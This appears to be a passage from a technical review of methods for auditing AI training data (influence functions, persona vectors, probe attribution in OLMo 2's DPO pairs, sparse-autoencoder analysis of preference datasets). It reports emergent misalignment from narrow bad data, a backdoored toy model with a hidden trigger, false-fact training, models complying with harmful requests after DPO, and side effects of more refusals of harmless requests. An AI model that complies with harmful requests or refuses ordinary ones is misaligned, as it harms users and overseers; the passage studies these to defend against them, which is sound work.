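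Compressed gradients reduce the burden by letting an auditor test dozens of suspicions in an afternoon, and Min and colleagues propose that language models could assemble the target sets. Li and colleagues' approach needs only a visibly wrong behaviour, and an auditor can also measure influence toward a concept in activation space instead of toward examples. All of these methods still begin with something a person has thought to look for. An auditor who had never noticed the HH-RLHF crowdworkers' preference for broken web addresses would have no reason to collect pairs in which a response containing one loses.

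## Ranking pairs by directions in activation space

An influence score measures how a training pair affects the specific texts in a target set. Auditors usually care about broader behaviour, such as whether a model flatters its users or helps with crimes. A text that shows this behaviour also has a topic, layout and vocabulary, which all shape its gradient. If the target is a single answer, the highest-scoring training pairs may share its wording but have little to do with the behaviour.

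In *Concept Influence*, for example, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of ordinary and extremist opinions and asked it how to get revenge on someone. Its answer recommended a black-market weapon but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to sort the training data into topics and added up each topic's influence on this answer. The most influential topics included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

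Layout can matter even more than vocabulary. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put the questions from five benchmarks (trivia, reading, arithmetic, science and code) into seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice from A to D, or structured data, to make 35 datasets. After a correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks in the same class of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while gradients from the same questions in different classes of format had a similarity of about zero. The pattern held in models from 1 to 13 billion parameters, from early pretraining to DPO.

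Kim and colleagues also looked at data that LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning examples, had selected for a multiple-choice test. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool it came from. This is a problem for an auditor who reads the selection as evidence of what taught the model a behaviour, though not necessarily for someone who wants a higher test score, since practice in the right format helps.

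These measurements come from single answers, whereas the gradient of a preference pair is a difference between two responses, so a format that both responses share may partly cancel. If only the chosen response has the format, it will not cancel, and the auditor can't use the score to distinguish it from the behaviour they have in mind.

Using more target texts helps if they differ in everything except the behaviour. Contrasting good and bad answers also helps. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions and had a language model score how well aligned each one was. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for that question, so anything the good and bad answers had in common, such as being in English, tended to cancel out. Kowal and colleagues instead change the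 formula.

### Replacing the target text with a concept

Methods that rank pairs this way usually start with a persona vector, a direction in activation space that tracks a character trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. Anthropic researchers introduced the technique in 2025. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to rebuild the "evil" vector. The model generates 1,000 pairs of responses, one evil and one helpful, and the researchers discard any pair that is incoherent or fails to show the trait. They average the activations over the tokens of the evil responses, do the same for the helpful ones, and subtract the helpful average from the evil average.

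Let v be this direction, and let a(x) be the model's activation vector on a text x at the layer where v was found. The dot product v·a(x) then measures how strongly the trait is active while the model processes x. Concept Influence puts this number where the basic influence formula has the target loss:

influence_v(k) = −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(k)

A positive score means that extra weight on example k would make the trait more active. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but the approximations below are correct only with it. The formula still needs a text x, for which they use the fine-tuned model's answers that show the trait most strongly. The scores therefore still depend somewhat on wording, but the gradient now reflects what makes the model represent the answer as evil instead of what makes each of its words more likely. For the revenge question, the most influential topics became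 historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

Activations at a layer do not depend on the weights in later layers, so those weights contribute nothing to the score. If training changes a behaviour only in those later layers, Concept Influence will miss it.

### From gradients to a dot product

Concept Influence needs as much computation as ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues derive two much faster methods from it, one of which, projection difference, was already part of the persona vectors work. They begin by setting H to the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two gradients. Both gradients pass through the activations, so the chain rule can split them. Let J(x) be the matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of the activation vector on text x changes with each weight, and let g_k be the gradient of example k's loss with respect to its own activations.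 The score becomes

−vᵀ M g_k, where M = J(x) J(k)ᵀ

The matrix M describes how training on one text changes the activations on another. A training step on example k pushes that example's activations in the direction −g_k, and M converts that push into a shift in the activations on x.

The next step also sets M to the identity, which leaves −v·g_k. This assumes that a push on the training example's activations produces the same shift in the activations of every other text. It also removes the target text from the formula, so there is no target wording for a training example to match.

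Computing g_k still takes a backward pass through the model. To avoid that, Kowal and colleagues replace −g_k with the difference between two sets of activations, one on the training response y_k and one on the response ŷ_k that the model itself would give to the same prompt x_k:

projection difference(k) = v·[ a(x_k, y_k) − a(x_k, ŷ_k) ]

The reasoning is that training moves the model from what it would have written towards the training response, so an evil response gets a low score if the model would have written something just as evil.

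Finally, leaving out the model's own response gives v·a(x_k, y_k), which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. It measures how much of the trait each training response contains, whether or not the response would teach the model anything new.

The paper calls these methods first-order approximations, but they can be less accurate than that term suggests. The chain rule is exact, but setting M to the identity can introduce large errors, and a difference in activations may not point in the same direction as the gradient. The derivation shows what each shortcut assumes, but experiments are needed to determine whether those assumptions matter.

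| Method | Work for each training example | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Gradient of the loss | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradient of the loss | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Activations on two responses, one of which the model must first generate | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activations on one response | 57 |

The times for the gradient methods leave out preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. Most of the time for projection difference goes into generating the model's own responses. Preference data makes this step unnecessary, because each pair already has a second response to compare with.

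### Filtering data that makes models misbehave

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave more widely. They used four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained extremist opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The researchers ranked the examples with each method, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model, and had a language model score the retrained model's answers for the trait from 0 to 100.

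Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the top-ranked subset.

For the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The fast methods beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as it did for the opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods.

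The derivation would predict this failure. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so the base model's activations on it need not point along the "evil" direction. Training on many wrong sums still makes the model more evil, because of a connection between wrong sums and evil text. M contains that connection, but the fast methods discard it. The gradient methods also had the advantage of using the fine-tuned model's answers to the evaluation questions. The fast methods used only the base model and the training data, so a developer can run them before training. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the training data is far from the behaviour of concern, and the fast methods when it is close.

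The methods ranked differently in other settings. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest this is because the untrained model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own response helped. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the persona-vector methods on both traits, and Vector Filter did well.

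Vector Filter also did best on OpenAssistant Conversations, a real, volunteer-written dataset that is 2–3% toxic. Training a base model on all of the dataset's English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. The method suits this dataset because toxic messages are easy to recognise. The evil score was only 1.5 points lower than with the full dataset because training on the full dataset did little harm.

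A ranking can predict a model's behaviour without reliably identifying bad examples. In one of Paulo and colleagues' tests, half the training data was good advice and half was bad. WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads the text, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the retrained model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, because some bad examples affect behaviour more than others. In a dataset containing only bad career advice, removing a random 20% barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was about 45%. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Correcting labels therefore requires the classifier's kind of accuracy, even if that doesn't reveal which examples drive a behaviour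 someone wants to change.

### False data that persona vectors cannot rank

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether persona vectors can warn of misalignment before training when the data contains nothing harmful. They picked 12 facts about current events that the model Qwen3.6-27B strongly believed and wrote two datasets that taught a false version of each. For one dataset, they instructed the model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, so only questions and answers remained.

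For 11 of the 12 facts, the dataset written under instructions to assert the falsehood caused more misalignment than the other. The researchers projected both datasets onto eight persona vectors, using the model as it was before training. Both scored higher for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching datasets that stated the true fact. But their scores were about the same as each other's on every trait, so the projections could be used to detect false data but not to tell which dataset would cause more misalignment.

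The damage did track how much the model still represented the true fact after training on the false one. Among the models trained on the more harmful datasets, this correlated at 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers on one set of test questions. It can only be measured after training, so projecting the data through the original model cannot replace it.

The persona vectors did better than text-based filters. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, used to score harm, flagged at most 1.2%. The comparison is weak because neither filter was set up to detect false statements, and a language model prompted to check the facts might well have found them. The persona vectors are similarly limited to the traits that someone chose to build vectors for.

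### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Those experiments all used SFT on single responses, and most used data that researchers had designed to cause problems. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) applied the same idea to preference pairs and to a problem that nobody had introduced on purpose. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the non-profit Ai2. Ai2 publishes the preferred and rejected responses it trains on, and it released versions of the model from just before and just after DPO, so outsiders can see what preference training changed.

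The model refused harmful requests before DPO. After DPO, it still refused them on their own but often complied when they ended with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Both versions refused in all 100 attempts when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the prompt also limited the message to 50 words, the pre-DPO version still always refused, but the post-DPO version complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern across 120 prompts from real conversations in the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset, and a stronger one in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

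OLMo 2 is an unusually realistic test case because its behaviour really changed and the complete set of preference pairs that might explain the change is available. Like other real datasets, this one has no labels showing which examples are bad. Studies such as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which traces behaviours through gradients of a model's representations, get around this by planting bad examples.

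#### Building the probe

Xiao and Aranguri first needed prompts that isolated the behaviour. They had the language model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and attached one to three formatting instructions to each. Both versions of OLMo 2 answered every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers for toxicity. The researchers kept the 150 prompts that produced harmful answers only from the model after DPO, and only with the formatting instructions.

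For each of these prompts, they fed both models' responses through the model from before DPO and averaged the activations over each response. Subtracting one average from the other gives a behaviour difference vector:

b = ā(x, response after DPO) − ā(x, response before DPO)

The researchers averaged the 150 vectors into a single probe. To check that it captured the behaviour, they added the probe to the pre-DPO model's activations as the model answered requests. This made the model comply with many more harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, but had almost no effect on requests without one. Layers 19 and 20 worked best of those tested, and the researchers used layer 20 for the ranking.

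A training pair gets a vector of the same kind. The datapoint difference vector subtracts the average activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one, again using the model from before DPO:

d_k = ā(x_k, y_k⁺) − ā(x_k, y_k⁻)

This is the same subtraction as in projection difference, except that the rejected response replaces the one the model would have written. It also resembles the DPO gradient, which contains the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses. At the start of DPO, the model is identical to its reference copy, so every pair has an implicit reward gap of zero and the same weight in the gradient. Ranking pairs with the model from before DPO therefore avoids the main weakness of influence scores from a fully trained model, which is that they shrink when the model has already fitted a bad label.

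Each pair's score is the cosine similarity between d_k and the probe, which is their dot product divided by both their lengths. To see why the division matters, suppose activation space has just two directions, compliance with harmful requests and response length, and the probe is (4, 3) because compliant answers also tend to be longer than refusals. A pair whose chosen response complies and is the same length as the rejected one might have the vector (1, 0). A pair of harmless responses, with the chosen one much longer, might have (0, 10). Their dot products with the probe are 4 and 30, which would rank the harmless pair first. Their cosine similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, which puts the pairs in the right order. The harmless pair still scores far too high, because a probe picks up everything that consistently differs between the two sets of responses it came from, including length in this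 case.

#### What the ranking found

Xiao and Aranguri scored all 378,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2 7B. In the highest-scoring pairs, the prompt asked for offensive or explicit material, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. The top five prompts, whose pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.59, asked for crude comedy or sexual fiction about real people or fictional characters, or for mockery of a public figure's appearance.

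The pattern reversed at the bottom of the ranking, where the chosen responses refused and the rejected ones complied. Some of these labels look wrong. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, a user asks for a sarcastic rant about the inconsistencies in a children's television show, and the chosen response declines on the grounds that sarcasm is not productive. The ranking measures compliance against refusal, and labels can wrongly favor either one, so an auditor looking for excessive refusals could start from the bottom of the same list.

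The researchers then removed the 30,000 pairs with the highest scores, about 8% of the dataset, and repeated the DPO training. This reduced the rate of harmful responses on the 120 test prompts by 63%. They compared the probe with two other rankings. One used GPT-5-mini to score the toxicity of each response and ranked pairs by the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The other was a version of LESS adapted to DPO, with the 150 prompts used to build the probe as its target set. Removing 30,000 pairs reduced the rate of harmful responses most when the pairs were selected using the probe.

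The probe had an advantage when a large part of the dataset was removed at once, but both the language model and the gradient method did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed. This matters for anyone who plans to check flagged pairs by hand, because a reviewer will get through only the first few thousand.

Swapping the chosen and rejected labels of the top 30,000 pairs worked better than removing the pairs and reduced harmful responses by 78%. Xiao and Aranguri take this as a sign that the labels were systematically wrong, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Swapping any large set of pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused would probably make a model refuse more often, even if the original labels were correct.

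Swapping the labels slightly lowered the model's score on GSM8K, while removing the pairs did not. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often, as one would expect from a ranking that cannot separate pairs that wrongly reward compliance from pairs that rightly reward it.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four language models. Twenty models had written the dataset's responses, and the researchers chose the four with the highest share of their winning responses in the top 3,000 pairs. Each ranking method produced a different set of four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors and uses the highest similarity instead of the average.

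The 84% isn't directly comparable with the 63%. If the twenty models had contributed equally, dropping four of them would remove about 37% of the pairs, more than four times as many as the top 30,000. The result is still practical, since excluding a few sources takes much less judgement than reviewing individual pairs, and the model's GSM8K score did not fall.

#### The comparison with other methods

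Once the probe was built, ranking the whole dataset took 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and cost about $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost about $320, and scoring with the language model cost $500.

The $30 figure excludes the cost of building the probe. Xiao and Aranguri report that two models answered each of 8,000 prompts 100 times with the formatting instructions and 100 times without them, which produced 3.2 million responses for GPT-5-mini to score. Ranking the training pairs with a language model requires scoring only about 756,000 responses, two per pair. Building the probe therefore probably cost more than the ranking it was meant to undercut. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so it shares this cost. An auditor who already has a handful of good examples could avoid most of that expense, and the probe is cheaper for anyone scanning several datasets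 for the same behaviour.

The setup for the language model, GPT-5-mini, was also easy to improve. Its main instruction was a single sentence that asked for a toxicity score and did not mention refusals or formatting. A longer instruction that rewarded following the user's constraints produced no significant improvement. But the researchers did not try a prompt that described the behaviour, showed both responses in a pair and asked whether the pair would teach that behaviour. A larger model might also have done better. The gradient method may have had the problem that Kim and colleagues describe, since every prompt in its target set contained a formatting instruction, but nobody tested this explanation.

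Goodfire, where Aranguri works, sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that probes beat the alternatives. The data, checkpoints and test prompts are public, so others can repeat the comparison. The success may also depend on the behaviour being narrow. For most of the broader traits that Rosser and Lee studied in OLMo (*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*), none of the ranking methods beat random removal.

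### Labels from a rubric

The preferences in this dataset come from GPT-4o's ratings rather than people's choices. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the method, which follows the recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's earlier account of how it trains models, but uses a different pool of models to write the responses. Several models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, becomes the rejected response.

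None of the four criteria concerns harm. If a user asks for an insulting poem that rhymes, a vicious rhyming poem follows the instructions and gives the user what they asked for, while a refusal does neither. GPT-4o may therefore have applied the rubric correctly to many of the pairs that Xiao and Aranguri call mislabelled, in which case the flaw would be an annotator artifact caused by the rubric. The rubric could also explain why formatting instructions trigger the behaviour, since each instruction gives a compliant answer another way to earn points that a refusal cannot earn. The researchers did not test this by re-rating the pairs under a rubric that includes harm.

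Choosing the rejected response at random also adds some noise. Whether a pair provides any training signal about refusal depends on which models answered the prompt and which losing answer the procedure drew. If every model complied, the pair provides none, however harmful the prompt. This may partly explain why dropping four models had such a large effect.

The experiment therefore shows that a probe can trace a behaviour to errors in an automated labelling pipeline. Errors in human labels could be harder to trace. A single rubric applied 378,000 times produces consistent errors, so their difference vectors point in similar directions. Tired or careless annotators make many kinds of mistakes, and the difference vectors share no direction that a probe could match. Human biases, such as a preference for longer or more flattering responses, are more promising targets because they are as systematic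 as a rubric's errors.

### Looking for behaviours nobody has named

Xiao and Aranguri had noticed the formatting trick in LMSYS-Chat-1M before they built the probe. They also tried a version of the method that does not start from a known problem. They took a random sample of real user prompts, had the models from before and after DPO answer each one, and computed a behaviour difference vector for each prompt without averaging them. They then computed the cosine similarity between each vector and the difference vectors of a random sample of training pairs.

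The result is a large table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. A high value means that the model's answer to that prompt changed in the same way as the pair's chosen response differs from its rejected one. Ward's method, a clustering procedure, reorders the table by repeatedly merging the most similar groups of rows or columns. This produces blocks of similar values, and a person can read the prompts and pairs in each block to work out what they have in common.

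One block contained changes in formatting, and another contained longer replies to greetings. Two more involved harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The training pairs in one of these blocks rewarded compliance, as expected, but those in the other rewarded refusal. The dataset therefore contained conflicting pairs for the same kind of request, and the model learned to comply. An auditor who found only the pairs that rewarded refusal might have concluded that the data was safe.

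The analysis thus found a real safety problem that no one had specified in advance. But the blocks mixed harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction with harmful requests in general, and Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that the technique alone would have rediscovered the specific behaviour they started with. They suggest that automated methods for describing the clusters could make this possible. A random sample of prompts will also usually miss a behaviour that appears in one conversation in 10,000. Finally, someone has to read a block and recognise it as a problem, which is easier with harmful requests than with a slight political slant.

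This approach works only after preference training has finished, whereas Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* forecasts such changes beforehand. Kowal and colleagues reported another search without a named target, though in a toy setting. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce malicious output whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. They then used crosscoders, a type of sparse autoencoder trained here across several layers, to find features that appeared only because of that training. Ranking the training examples by their influence on these features separated triggered examples from clean ones with an average precision of up to 0.946, compared with 0.5 for chance. The method used no information about the trigger or the malicious output, but half of the training examples contained them, a far larger share than a real flaw would probably affect.

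## Describing what a preference dataset rewards with sparse autoencoders

Clustering the changes that DPO made in OLMo 2 revealed a problem nobody had specified, but only after training. Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF (short for the paper's title, *What's In My Human Feedback?*), works from the dataset alone. It lists the ways in which paired responses differ, names each difference, and estimates how much it raises or lowers a response's chance of being chosen. It needs no target set, probe or access to the model that will be trained on the data.

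They applied it to seven datasets, four of which have already been mentioned (HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and the LMArena votes). The other three are Reddit comments paired by their upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for Tulu 3, whose labelling recipe OLMo 2 follows.

### From pairs to named differences

A text encoder from OpenAI turns each response into a vector e of 1,536 numbers. The two responses in a pair are called A and B in random order, and subtracting one vector from the other gives d = e(A) − e(B). This difference holds information about how the responses differ, but its individual entries mean nothing to a reader. The SAE therefore turns it into a sparse list of features z. Leaving out constant terms, the computation is

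z = keep-largest(W d), d̂ = V z

where training adjusts the matrices W and V to bring the reconstruction d̂ close to d. The limit of about four active features out of 32 is an average over a batch of pairs, so two responses that differ in many ways can have more.

Most SAEs set negative activations to zero. Movva and colleagues keep them, so a feature such as "uses emojis" is positive when response A has more emojis and negative when response B does. Without this change, the SAE tended to learn the same difference twice, once for each direction.

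Thirty-two features is very few compared with the tens of thousands often used in SAEs that interpret a language model's activations. On Community Alignment, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct differences with reliable names from 24 to 72, though more of the features were redundant. A small SAE can also miss rare flaws. If four of 32 features are active per pair, the average feature is active in one pair in eight, so a flaw that affects one pair in a thousand is unlikely to get its own feature.

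To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's activations and describes what sets the responses apart. It does this five times with different examples. GPT-5-mini then applies all five descriptions to 300 new pairs. The description whose results correlate best with the feature's values becomes its name, provided the correlation is statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

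With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average correlation was 0.33. A name that passes is therefore related to its feature but may describe it loosely. On average, 19.6 of the 32 names passed. When the researchers replaced the SAE with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data varies most, only 4.9 passed.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) reused the design in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* and got a similar result. They found 18 reliable names for the SAE and four for PCA.

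### From differences to preferences

Nothing up to this point uses the labels. The named features are the dataset's measurable preferences, so a developer can check whether the responses differ in the intended ways before paying anyone to compare them. Finding the expressed preferences takes one more step, a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(α + β z + γ ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Including ℓ keeps a feature from seeming preferred only because it occurs with longer responses. If β is positive, annotators tend to choose the response with more of the feature. A one-standard-deviation increase in z multiplies the odds by e^β.

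Because β is hard to interpret on its own, Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate. They refit the regression with a simple indicator in place of z, equal to 1 if the feature is stronger in response A and 0 if it is stronger in response B, leaving out pairs where the feature is inactive. The change in win rate is then

Δwin = average of [ σ(α + β + γ ℓ) − σ(α + γ ℓ) ]

For refusals on LMArena it is −31 percentage points, one of the largest effects in the study. With two responses of equal length, this corresponds to α ≈ 0.64 and β ≈ −1.28, so the response with more of the refusal feature still wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%.

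Each regression includes only one feature, so when two features often occur together, the estimated effect of each can include some of the other's. This does not seem to be a serious problem for the strongest features. When the researchers put the top ten features from each of five datasets into a joint regression, 47 of the 50 still predicted the label.

### How much of the labels the features explain

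If the features capture what annotators respond to, they should predict which response wins. The table compares them with the text embeddings they come from and with a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on each dataset. The measure is AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Reward model | Text embeddings | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
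| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 |

On LMArena, 32 features do almost as well as a three-billion-parameter reward model. But on HH-RLHF they achieve only 30% of the reward model's improvement over chance, so a list of named features leaves out most of what a model can learn from that dataset. About two-thirds of the average shortfall is already present in the text embeddings, before the SAE is applied.

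Less readable features can predict preferences better. Wedgwood and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the choices of three LLM judges and extracted features from its last hidden layer. These reached an AUC of 0.81–0.84, compared with 0.61–0.66 for the SAE on embedding differences, but at most six of the 32 features had a reliable name. They take the gap in AUC as a sign that the judges' choices depend nonlinearly on the embeddings. However, the network also received the prompt, which the SAE did not, and this could explain part of the gap.

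As a second check, Movva and colleagues used the explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with four features active on the same response pair, and 60.4% matched at least one. For four random inactive features, the rate was 33.3%. The comparison was lenient because the model was told to count a match whenever the explanation mentioned the same subject as the feature, even if the annotator liked something and the feature was named for avoiding it. The high rate for random features also suggests that many feature names are broad enough to fit almost any explanation. The 27-point gap is still good evidence that the active features often concern what the annotator had in mind.

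Finally, three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated the 47 features that had predicted the label in the joint regressions. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. The raters judged whether each feature's name was clear and worth exploring, but not whether it correctly described the pairs, so their ratings provide little evidence about the names' accuracy.

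### Refusals, uncertainty and sustainability

The refusal penalty is the largest effect on LMArena. In the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, voters almost always chose the response that complied with a toxic or sexual request. Responses without sexual roleplay also did 14 points worse. The 14-point gap did not change when Movva and colleagues dropped every pair in which either response explicitly refused, so voters were not only reacting to refusals.

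The dropped pairs made up 8.8% of the dataset, but the refusal feature is active in 16%, so at least 45% of the pairs behind the 31-point figure contain no explicit refusal. The penalty for an explicit refusal is therefore probably larger than 31 points.

Earlier work without SAEs supports this. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 LMArena comparisons with a classifier trained to separate ethical refusals from refusals due to lack of ability or information. Ethical refusals cut the win rate from 36% to 8%, according to the summary in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026). The 36% is presumably below 50% because voters can declare a tie.

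On HH-RLHF, responses that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly win 14 points less often. Responses that give advice instead of asking a clarifying question win 7 points more often. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from these preferences to avoid expressing any uncertainty, and note that earlier research found HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

The feature's name combines uncertainty with deflection, though, so the feature does not quite show that the crowdworkers disliked honest doubt. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different text encoder, the closest feature was about responses that dodge the question by expressing confusion. A worker can reasonably mark down "I'm not sure what you mean" as a reply to a clear question. But the dataset may contain too few examples of justified uncertainty for a reward model to learn to distinguish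 it from evasion.

Community Alignment has the strangest result, a 34-point penalty for responses that emphasise sustainability, even though 75% of its annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that these responses were penalised because sustainability had little to do with the question. A user who wanted ideas for an elegant outfit was told to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to consider the environmental impact of the web host. The prompt for diverse values probably explains why such answers are common in this dataset.

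This explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading examples. The annotators' values also matter, since the size of the sustainability penalty in the same paper varies significantly with their politics and country. A better test would repeat the regression on prompts where the environment is relevant. The SAE receives only the responses, so it represents an unwanted lecture about recycling in much the same way as a good answer to a question about recycling.

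A reward model trained on these labels may penalise sustainability in every context, whatever the annotators meant. The labels are mostly sound, and the flaw is in which responses the dataset includes. Flipping labels would make the data worse, but adding pairs where sustainability is relevant might fix the problem.

### One feature, opposite preferences

Each dataset has its own SAE, so features from different datasets don't correspond exactly. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues took a set of general feature names and sampled 10,000 random response pairs from each dataset. They then had GPT-5-mini mark which response in each pair fitted each name better.

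Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasises harms helps on Reddit and hurts on Community Alignment. LMArena voters like an informal, expressive tone, while the largest effect on PRISM is a dislike of that tone. Some of these differences may come from the questions, since people ask for different things on Reddit than in a study about values. The regressions control only for length.

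The most consequential disagreement concerns harmful requests. The table shows related features from four of the separate SAEs.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 points |

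LMArena and Tulu 3 reward compliance, while HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF reward refusal. Developers often combine several preference datasets, and a reward model trained on all four would receive contradictory labels for similar requests. WIMHF found the tendency in Tulu 3 without anyone looking for it. The result fits what the probe found in OLMo 2's related data, where GPT-4o had applied a rubric that does not mention harm.

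LLM judges don't necessarily share this tendency. When Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge pairs from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment, the effect of complying with harmful requests on win rate was about six points lower than with human annotators. On a set of legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 also favored suggestions such as surveillance technology or lawsuits much less than Reddit users did. Replacing people with a model changes which preferences the labels contain, and the rubric can also change them.

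Annotators also disagree within a dataset. Community Alignment records who labelled each pair, so Movva and colleagues could let the coefficient vary from person to person. They assumed that annotator a's coefficient comes from a normal distribution,

β_a ~ N(β, τ²)

where β is the average preference and τ measures how much people differ. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with β = −0.37 and τ = 0.42. Most annotators prefer lists, but the model estimates that 18% prefer paragraphs. For sustainability, β is −0.28 and τ is 0.22, which implies that about one annotator in ten favours it.

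Coefficients for each annotator help distinguish minority tastes from mistakes, since someone who consistently chooses paragraphs is not making errors. The researchers suggest adapting a model to each user's formatting preferences but not to their political preferences. Learning one annotator's preference for lists or paragraphs from 16 conversations improved the AUC for predicting that annotator's other choices by up to 1.1%.

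### Flipping the refusal labels

To test whether the refusal feature could be used to repair data, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B and measured its accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. For each question, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is correct, so a model that guesses will be right 25% of the time (*RewardBench 2*, 2025).

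With the original labels, the reward model was right 8.9% of the time, so far below chance that it must have learned to prefer unsafe responses. After 1,000 flips, it was right 46.2% of the time. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, which includes mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

The paper reports no control in which the researchers flipped the same number of random labels. That matters less than usual here, because the noise from random flips could raise an accuracy of 8.9% towards 25% but not past it. The paper also lacks a more useful comparison, with a simpler way of choosing which pairs to flip. The SAE was mainly useful for revealing the problem. Once someone knew to look for refusals of toxic requests, a language model could easily find them, and it might choose pairs better than a feature that is often active when nobody refuses.

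As with the swapped labels in OLMo 2's data, the improvement doesn't prove that each original label was wrong. Some of the flips reward debatable refusals. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an interview with a plane crash survivor who has evidently eaten the other passengers. One model writes a darkly comic scene that only hints at this, and the other refuses. Voters picked the scene, and a developer might agree with them. The researchers did not report separately whether the new reward model also favours refusals of harmless requests, which would be the obvious side effect. After the flips, the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

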